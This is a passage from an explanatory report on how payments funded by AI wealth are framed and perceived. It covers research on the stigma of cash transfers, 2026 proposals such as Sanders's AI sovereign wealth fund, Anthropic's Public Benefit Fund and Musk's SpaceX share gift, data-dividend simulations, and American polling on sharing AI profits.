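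In both cases the funding source changed which design people preferred. The finding for the left is tentative because each combination of design and funding appeared in only some of the pairs, which makes real differences harder to detect.

These sources were all taxes or cuts. Yeung told every group that taxes would fund the payment, so that experiment cannot show how much mentioning taxes reduced support. The Ugandan and Ghanaian experiments named oil, aid and taxes, but they measured how closely people watched the government, not whether they wanted payments from it. None of these studies compared voters' support for the same income payment when it came from a tax, a wealth fund or a natural resource. They therefore did not directly test the idea that voters would accept an owner's share more readily than a tax-funded benefit, and polls on AI wealth cannot do so if they give every respondent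 the same wording.

Yeung suggested another untested description of a basic income, "an earned right", and warned that it would help only if it were true and conservatives believed it. Americans already see Social Security this way, but a basic income would be harder to describe as earned because it would also go to people who have never worked.

### Winning votes and respecting recipients

A description can raise support for a payment without improving how voters see the people who receive it. In a 2025 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 54% of Americans said the government spent too little on "assistance for those in need", and 22% said it spent too much. About six in ten also said that personal choices were a major reason why people remain poor or homeless. Many respondents must have wanted the government to spend more on people whom they partly blamed for needing help.

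"Assistance to the poor" is one of the most popular phrases in American polling on public spending, but it describes the payment as help for need, the kind of message that left recipients in Nairobi expecting more stigma than the community message did. Charities may be able to drop such language without losing donations, since American donors' pledges hardly depended on the message, but governments might lose votes, judging by how much more support "assistance to the poor" gets than "welfare".

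The freedom study came closest to measuring effects on both support and dignity, because the same message increased support and weakened stereotypes. The weaker stereotypes are evidence about stigma held by others, which bears on one part of dignity, but the study does not show whether recipients would feel freer or more respected if they read the same message. *The Meaning of Money Matters*, a summary by Thomas and colleagues, reports effects on both recipients and public support, but it draws on recipients in Kenya and on Americans' support for basic income, and the messages differed. The community message was most effective in Nairobi, while individual freedom appealed to American conservatives.

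A government may not be able to get around this by using one description in the campaign and another in its letters to recipients, because recipients hear the campaign too. In Essex, the government's talk of fairness to taxpayers contradicted what claimants believed about their own benefits.

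## Payments from AI wealth: the proposals and the polls

Anyone who proposes sharing AI wealth has to explain why companies' money should go to the public, and in 2026 several people gave more than one reason. Their proposals ranged from a compulsory tax on companies to a gift from the world's richest person.

### Public funds

In an early proposal from 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford suggested a Windfall Clause, a contract committing an AI company to give away part of any future profits that were huge even relative to the world economy. Signing would be voluntary, so the money would begin as a gift. A company that signed would then owe the money, although the people who received it might never hear of the contract.

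A year later, in 2021, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a compulsory scheme. According to Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, companies above a certain size would have given shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to an "American Equity Fund", which would have paid every adult in cash and company stock. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a stake in the growth that AI brings. The British magazine Prospect reports that Altman has also proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to a national fund and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. A 5% stake equals two years' contributions under the 2021 plan.

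Senator Bernie Sanders would take ten times as much. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The United States has about 343 million people, so the sum works out:

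5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 343 million people ≈ $1,020 each

A family of four would get about $4,080 a year, which is close to Alaska's oil dividend in 2026. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and the fund's payments would equal about 3% of that. Sanders hopes the fund's growth could eventually guarantee everyone a "decent and dignified standard of living". To pay each person $1,000 a month at the same 5% rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion.

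Sanders says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Recipients would also bear some of the losses, because a 5% dividend from a fund that had lost half its value would be about $510. Unless the companies paid the fund 5% a year in dividends, it would have to sell shares to cover the payments. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

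That matters because the shares carry votes. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use those votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. Recipients would therefore have some indirect say over the wealth they shared. A fund that sold its shares to pay the dividend would gradually lose that power.

Sanders offers two justifications for the payment. The first is that the public should share the wealth that a public resource creates, which makes the payment an owner's share. The second is that AI is built on the creative work of tens of millions of people, which makes the payment closer to an earned return. In July, Diamant described public ownership of AI companies as still far from becoming law.

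Donald Trump has shown interest in something similar. In June he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and promised that the public would become very rich. He did not say whether "giving back" meant returning what belongs to people or the kind of generosity a successful business shows its home town. In 2025 he had ordered officials to draft plans for a national wealth fund, and his government has since bought into Intel, US Steel and other companies.

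On a narrower basis, the British Labour MP Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the profits when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company. One of his examples is a connection to the electricity grid, which data centres may wait until 2033 to get. The fund's share would be an ordinary return on an investment. It would also resemble Paine's ground-rent, since the company would pay to use something limited that others then could not use. This would be easier to explain than a claim on all AI wealth, but it would probably raise less money.

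### Gifts from companies and their owners

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and committed 5% of its shares to it. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to non-profits and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses of the fund, and cites workers unsettled by AI as one reason for it. Anthropic notes that technology companies often award more and more stock to their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public benefit instead. This comparison presents the shares as something the company could have kept for its own people.

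Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, puts the contribution at 846,840,960 shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for their first public sale on November 18, which made the fund's stake worth about $70 billion. Divided equally among everyone in the United States, that would be a single payment of about $205 each. If the fund instead paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $10 a year.

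Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the stake each time the share price holds 50% above the previous milestone, and the first milestones after the sale are $124.50 and about $187. But the fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, and until the board approves other arrangements it decides where the money goes. Nobody outside Anthropic has a claim to the money. For recipients, it would be a gift or, if the fund chose people who had lost work, help based on need.

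Elon Musk's gift is harder to classify, because the recipients become owners. In October he promised every American child a share in SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns his AI business, xAI. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, valued the promise at about $10.8 billion, or 1% of his SpaceX holdings. In November SpaceX said it would give one newly issued share to each active Trump Account, an investment account the government created for children, and that Musk would match it. The two shares were worth about $255 (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*). SpaceX was to transfer its shares in December 2026, and Musk will transfer his in June 2027.

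Musk called shares "stakes in the future economy", which is how defenders of an owner's share talk. But no child had a prior right to the SpaceX shares, so Paine and Ferguson would consider them a gift. They differ from a gift of cash because a child who holds a share owns it as fully as any other investor, and any later income from it is not a favour. Musk has also promised another share every year, but each of those would be a new gift that he could decide not to give.

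The children would own stock but have little say in the company, because SpaceX's new shares would carry about 0.1% of the votes, while Musk controls about 82%. Families generally cannot sell donated stock until five years have passed or the child's account leaves its growth period, whichever comes first.

Parents may feel grateful to Musk, but other SpaceX shareholders, including pension funds, would also pay for the gift. SpaceX will create its half by issuing new shares, which makes every existing share worth slightly less. Musk owns about 45% of the company, so the other shareholders would bear about 55% of the cost of that half. If all of the nearly 70 million accounts received two shares, the gift would be worth nearly $18 billion, and the other shareholders would pay about $4.9 billion of it.

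It is also unclear how many children will benefit. The government opened more than 60 million of the accounts automatically, but parents have to verify their identity and claim an account before they can manage it. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*, reports that parents claimed fewer than 1% of these accounts in the first week. SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts count as active. If they don't, the gift would have reached roughly ten million children on the October figures, instead of 70 million.

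| Proposal | What it tells recipients the money is | Who could stop the payments | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, 2020 | A company's promise to share extreme profits | Nobody, once a company had signed | Researchers' proposal |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund, April 2026 | A citizen's stake in growth | Whoever ran the fund | Company's proposal |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | An owner's share, partly earned | Congress | Introduced in the Senate |
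| Trump's remarks, June 2026 | Something companies give back | Not settled | Stated interest |
| Byrne's fund, August 2026 | A return on public investment | Parliament | MP's proposal |
| Anthropic's fund, October 2026 | A contribution to the public benefit | Anthropic's board | Shares in the fund |
| Musk's shares, October 2026 | A gift of ownership | Musk and SpaceX, before each transfer | First transfer due in December 2026 |

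The payments closest to reaching people are the ones they have the least right to claim. Musk and Anthropic could act within weeks because they needed no legislation, while proposals that would make people owners by right must first pass a legislature.

### The same $1,000 from a company

An American could receive $1,000 with a letter from a national fund explaining that the money is her share of the year's return on companies the public partly owns. The same amount could instead come with a letter from an AI company explaining that its board has decided to share its success. Anthropic's fund could afford a single $1,000 payment of the second kind to about 70 million people.

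The first recipient can complain if the money is late or smaller than she expected, while the second can only be disappointed. If he asks why his sister was left out, the company can answer that it was never obliged to include anybody. He may also wonder what the company wants. Prospect suggests that Altman may see 5% of OpenAI as a bargain price for insurance against regulation, and that a wealth fund of AI shares might be best understood as such insurance, "maybe even as a bribe". People in western Kenya who refused GiveDirectly's cash were similarly suspicious of a rich stranger with no obvious reason to be generous.

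The closest evidence about the second letter is the American experiment by Kassirer and colleagues, in which money from a charity caused more shame than money from the government but made people feel more cared for. An AI company differs from a charity, however, because it sells things to the people it would be paying, and some of them may blame it for the loss of their jobs.

For those people the payment would look like compensation, whatever its official name. Someone who used to earn $50,000 would get about a week's wages. People can welcome a small payment as a dividend, which does not have to match any loss, but find the same amount insulting as compensation.

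The company could call its $1,000 "your share". Ownership wording made Americans more willing to claim tax credits and stimulus cheques, but those who qualified were legally entitled to that money. The company's board would be calling people owners while keeping the right to pay them nothing the next year. Politicians have cut Alaska's public dividend, but Alaskans can vote against them.

Trump Accounts may soon let researchers compare how parents feel about real money from different givers. The government puts $1,000 into the accounts of citizens born from 2025 to 2028. Michael and Susan Dell are giving $250 to each of 25 million children who were born too early for that payment and live in areas below an income limit. SpaceX and Musk are adding shares. The deposits go into the same kind of account and differ only in giver, amount and rules. A trial that held the amount and rules constant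 would better isolate the effect of the giver.

### Did people earn it?

The strongest argument that an AI payment is not charity is that the public helped to build AI. More than 1,000 people, including Andrew Yang and the economist Vernon Smith, have signed the AI Pledge for Humanity, which calls for a universal basic income funded from AI. The pledge says that AI was "trained on the labor of all", meaning everything people have written, drawn, composed and filmed, and that publicly funded research also made it possible. It calls the income a "rightful dividend" and says it "isn't charity".

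If this is right, it answers White's objection that surfers would get something for nothing, since a surfer who has never had a job may have posted hundreds of reviews and photographs that AI companies used. It would also justify calling a basic income "an earned right", as Yeung suggested.

But this argument is a poor justification for an equal national payment. Someone who wrote Wikipedia articles for ten years gave the companies far more than someone who never went online, and a newborn baby gave them nothing. Contributions also came from around the world. Sanders says that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", yet his dividend would go to people in America. If people earn the payment by contributing to the training data, a novelist in Lagos has a better claim than an American who has never published anything.

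People who did the work could also say they are owed more than $1,000. A writer whose books a company copied may want a fee and the right to refuse. An equal dividend would give her neither, and it would pay her the same as everyone else for work that only she had done.

### When a dividend follows the data

The alternative, known as a data dividend, is to pay people according to what their data contributed. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated such payments using ten datasets, including income records, medical records and product reviews. They trained models on each dataset to do simple sorting tasks, such as recognising spam. They then estimated how much better or worse each model would have done without each person's record, and divided a fixed pool of money accordingly.

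Turning those scores into payments is difficult because some records make a model worse, and nobody expects their owners to pay a fine. Vincent and colleagues tried four rules for setting the payments. The table applies them to an invented group of four people who share $4,000. Ana's data improved the model by 2 points and Ben's by 1 point. Carl's made it worse by 1 point and Dee's by 100 points.

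| Rule | Ana (+2) | Ben (+1) | Carl (−1) | Dee (−100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all scores equally until the lowest is zero | $1,351 | $1,338 | $1,311 | $0 |
| Reward the size of the effect, good or bad | $40 | $0 | $0 | $3,960 |
| Pay only for data that helped | $2,667 | $1,333 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay the better half twice as much as the rest | $1,333 | $1,333 | $667 | $667 |
| Equal share, with no scores | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

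There is a case for each rule, even for rewarding harmful data, because a record that confuses a model can help engineers find a mistake. Ana could reasonably prefer the third rule and Dee the second, and the data don't show which is right.

In the simulations, the choice of rule greatly affected how equal the payments were. Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. The first rule produced nearly equal payments when each person had supplied one record. Under the second and third rules, payments for some datasets scored around 80, compared with 39.1 for incomes in the United States. In one simulation the average payment was $1, and a small group received $25 to $50 each.

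The Amazon and Yelp reviews showed a different kind of inequality. Some people had written many more reviews than others, so even a flat fee per review produced very unequal payments. When the researchers added up the effects of each person's reviews, so that helpful and harmful ones offset each other, and then applied the first rule, the index fell to 1.6 or less. A government could therefore design data dividends to be almost equal, but it would still have to score everyone's data, even though the scores would barely affect the payments.

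Payments also differed by sex, race and age. Under the second rule, the typical man in the income dataset received 2.5 times as much as the typical woman. In a German credit dataset, people under 40 received 1.5 times as much as older people. The gaps were wider under the third rule, where the typical member of the lower-paid group received, on average, 24% of what the typical member of the other group did. Only the first rule, which paid nearly everybody the same, avoided large gaps.

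These models were small, and the paper was a working draft. Systems like Claude and ChatGPT learn from vastly more text, so the effect of any one person's words would be far smaller and harder to measure. The paper's estimates of each record's effect had a correlation of 0.93 with the true effects for its simplest models, but 0.24 for neural networks, the type of model behind today's AI. A company that used such a method now would be basing people's payments largely on noise. A government would find the method harder still to use, because it would need access to the companies' data and models.

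A data dividend could also hurt the people it was meant to honour. A company that paid by contribution would in effect send Carl a statement that his data had been worth nothing, much like the letters from Anderson's imaginary State Equality Board. Alaska's first dividend, which paid longer-standing residents more, failed in the Supreme Court partly because it ranked citizens in this way, and a data dividend could rank people even without a law that did so.

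Treating the payment as an equal share of common knowledge removes the need to score who wrote what, and it covers babies and people who have never been online. On this version of the argument, AI companies draw on language, science and culture that nobody now alive created alone, much as Paine's farmers drew on the soil, and everybody inherits an equal part. But because this version doesn't claim that people earned the money, it can't be used to answer White's objection. People who base their self-respect on what they contribute would get an inheritance instead of recognition.

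The common-ownership argument also does not determine how large the payment should be. Paine estimated that a tenth of the value of farmed land came from the original soil, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Knowledge, unlike land, is not used up when a company learns from it, and companies also spent heavily on chips and research. Altman's 5% and Sanders's 50% are both political choices, and a recipient told that she owns the common part of AI could fairly ask how large that part is.

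### What Americans told pollsters

Between June 3 and June 8, 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults which of seven AI policies they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt, and let them choose as many as they liked. According to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the most popular choice, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and redistribute the revenue "using an AI dividend payment to all Americans". Free retraining for workers (37.3%), making unemployment benefits easier to get (36.3%) and ending tax breaks for data centres (35.9%) were almost as popular. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

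The poll's margin of error is 3.1 points, so the dividend's lead over retraining could be due to chance. Three in five people did not tick the dividend. Those who did may have liked the dividend, the tax or both, and more than half of the sample was worried about the health effects of data centres. The question included no amount.

Support was much higher when Verasight asked about stock. According to Diamant, nearly seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. When Verasight told respondents that Sanders backed the idea, 64% still supported it.

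The 70% support for a public fund and the 40% support for a dividend are not directly comparable, because people can approve of a single proposal without much thought but tend to pick only a few favourites from a list. The stock survey also found 89% support for making companies disclose their safety tests and 81% for letting the government block risky AI systems, so respondents approved of most measures that would restrain AI companies. Their answers may reflect opposition to the companies more than a desire for a payment.

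The small effect of Sanders's name is more informative. Yeung suspected that party loyalty partly explained conservatives' resistance to basic income, but here naming one of the best-known politicians on the left reduced support by only about five points. However, voters had heard little of the case against the idea, and opponents' warnings can lower support, as Lim and Tanaka found in South Korea.

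British polling suggests why people may be suspicious of gifts from AI companies. Byrne cites a May poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London, in which 65% of the public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly. People who already expect to lose out may take a small payment from an AI company as confirmation that they will.

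### Equal owners who would rather have a job

In the largest survey, Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. It gave the results to Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, who reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that more people chose equal ownership of robots and AI systems by every citizen than any other answer. An even larger proportion wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat keener on private ownership than Democrats, but more of them favoured broad sharing than private ownership.

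The same respondents preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income as the response to job losses. Most thought jobs provide dignity and purpose. Even among younger people and non-voters, the groups most attracted to a life without work, fewer than 30% thought being free to pursue their interests would be good. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned towards basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred a guaranteed job.

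These answers look inconsistent. If every citizen owned an equal share of profitable robots, every citizen would receive an equal income without working, which is a basic income. Respondents may like that income as a return on property and dislike it as a benefit, which would support calling the payment a dividend. Or they may have wanted both the dividend and a job. The jobs question made them choose between work and money, and the ownership question did not mention work. This second explanation could be true even if the framing did not change how people felt about the payment, so the survey is weak evidence that the word "owner" increased support.

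In the imaginary setting, where there is almost no paid work, private ownership would leave most people with nothing to live on. Someone could therefore favour equal ownership there and still oppose Sanders's tax in 2026, when most adults live on wages.

*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticizes the wording of a different Blue Rose report, published in March 2026, about AI and the cost of living. One question asked people to choose between helping workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF calls this a false choice because new technology can raise workers' living standards too. It also objects that the survey described the economy as "rigged for the elite" and then counted the 64% who agreed as a finding,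 and that the report's stated purpose was to learn which messages win votes for Democrats.

This is a good reason not to treat Blue Rose's percentages as exact, though it applies more to the ownership result than to the jobs result. A Democratic message-tester might well word a question to make sharing look attractive, but it has less obvious reason to steer people away from basic income, the option loyal Democrats liked best.

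The preference for jobs conflicts with every proposal in the table, since each would pay people for owning, inheriting or being lucky, and none would give them something to do. It is consistent with Krebs and Anderson that people who expect AI to take their work ask for work. A $1,000 dividend could not replace a job, but as a supplement to wages it does not have to. The conflict would become serious if the payments grew large enough to live on, because a government would then have to decide whether to spend the money on dividends or on jobs.

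These polls provide evidence about legitimacy but hardly any about dignity, because no respondent received the money, felt proud or embarrassed about it, or had to explain it to a neighbour. The pollsters also did not test whether support changes when the same sum, on the same terms, is called an "AI dividend", "basic income", "welfare" or "a donation from an AI company". Verasight could have tested this in a similar way to how it tested the effect of naming Sanders as a backer of the fund.
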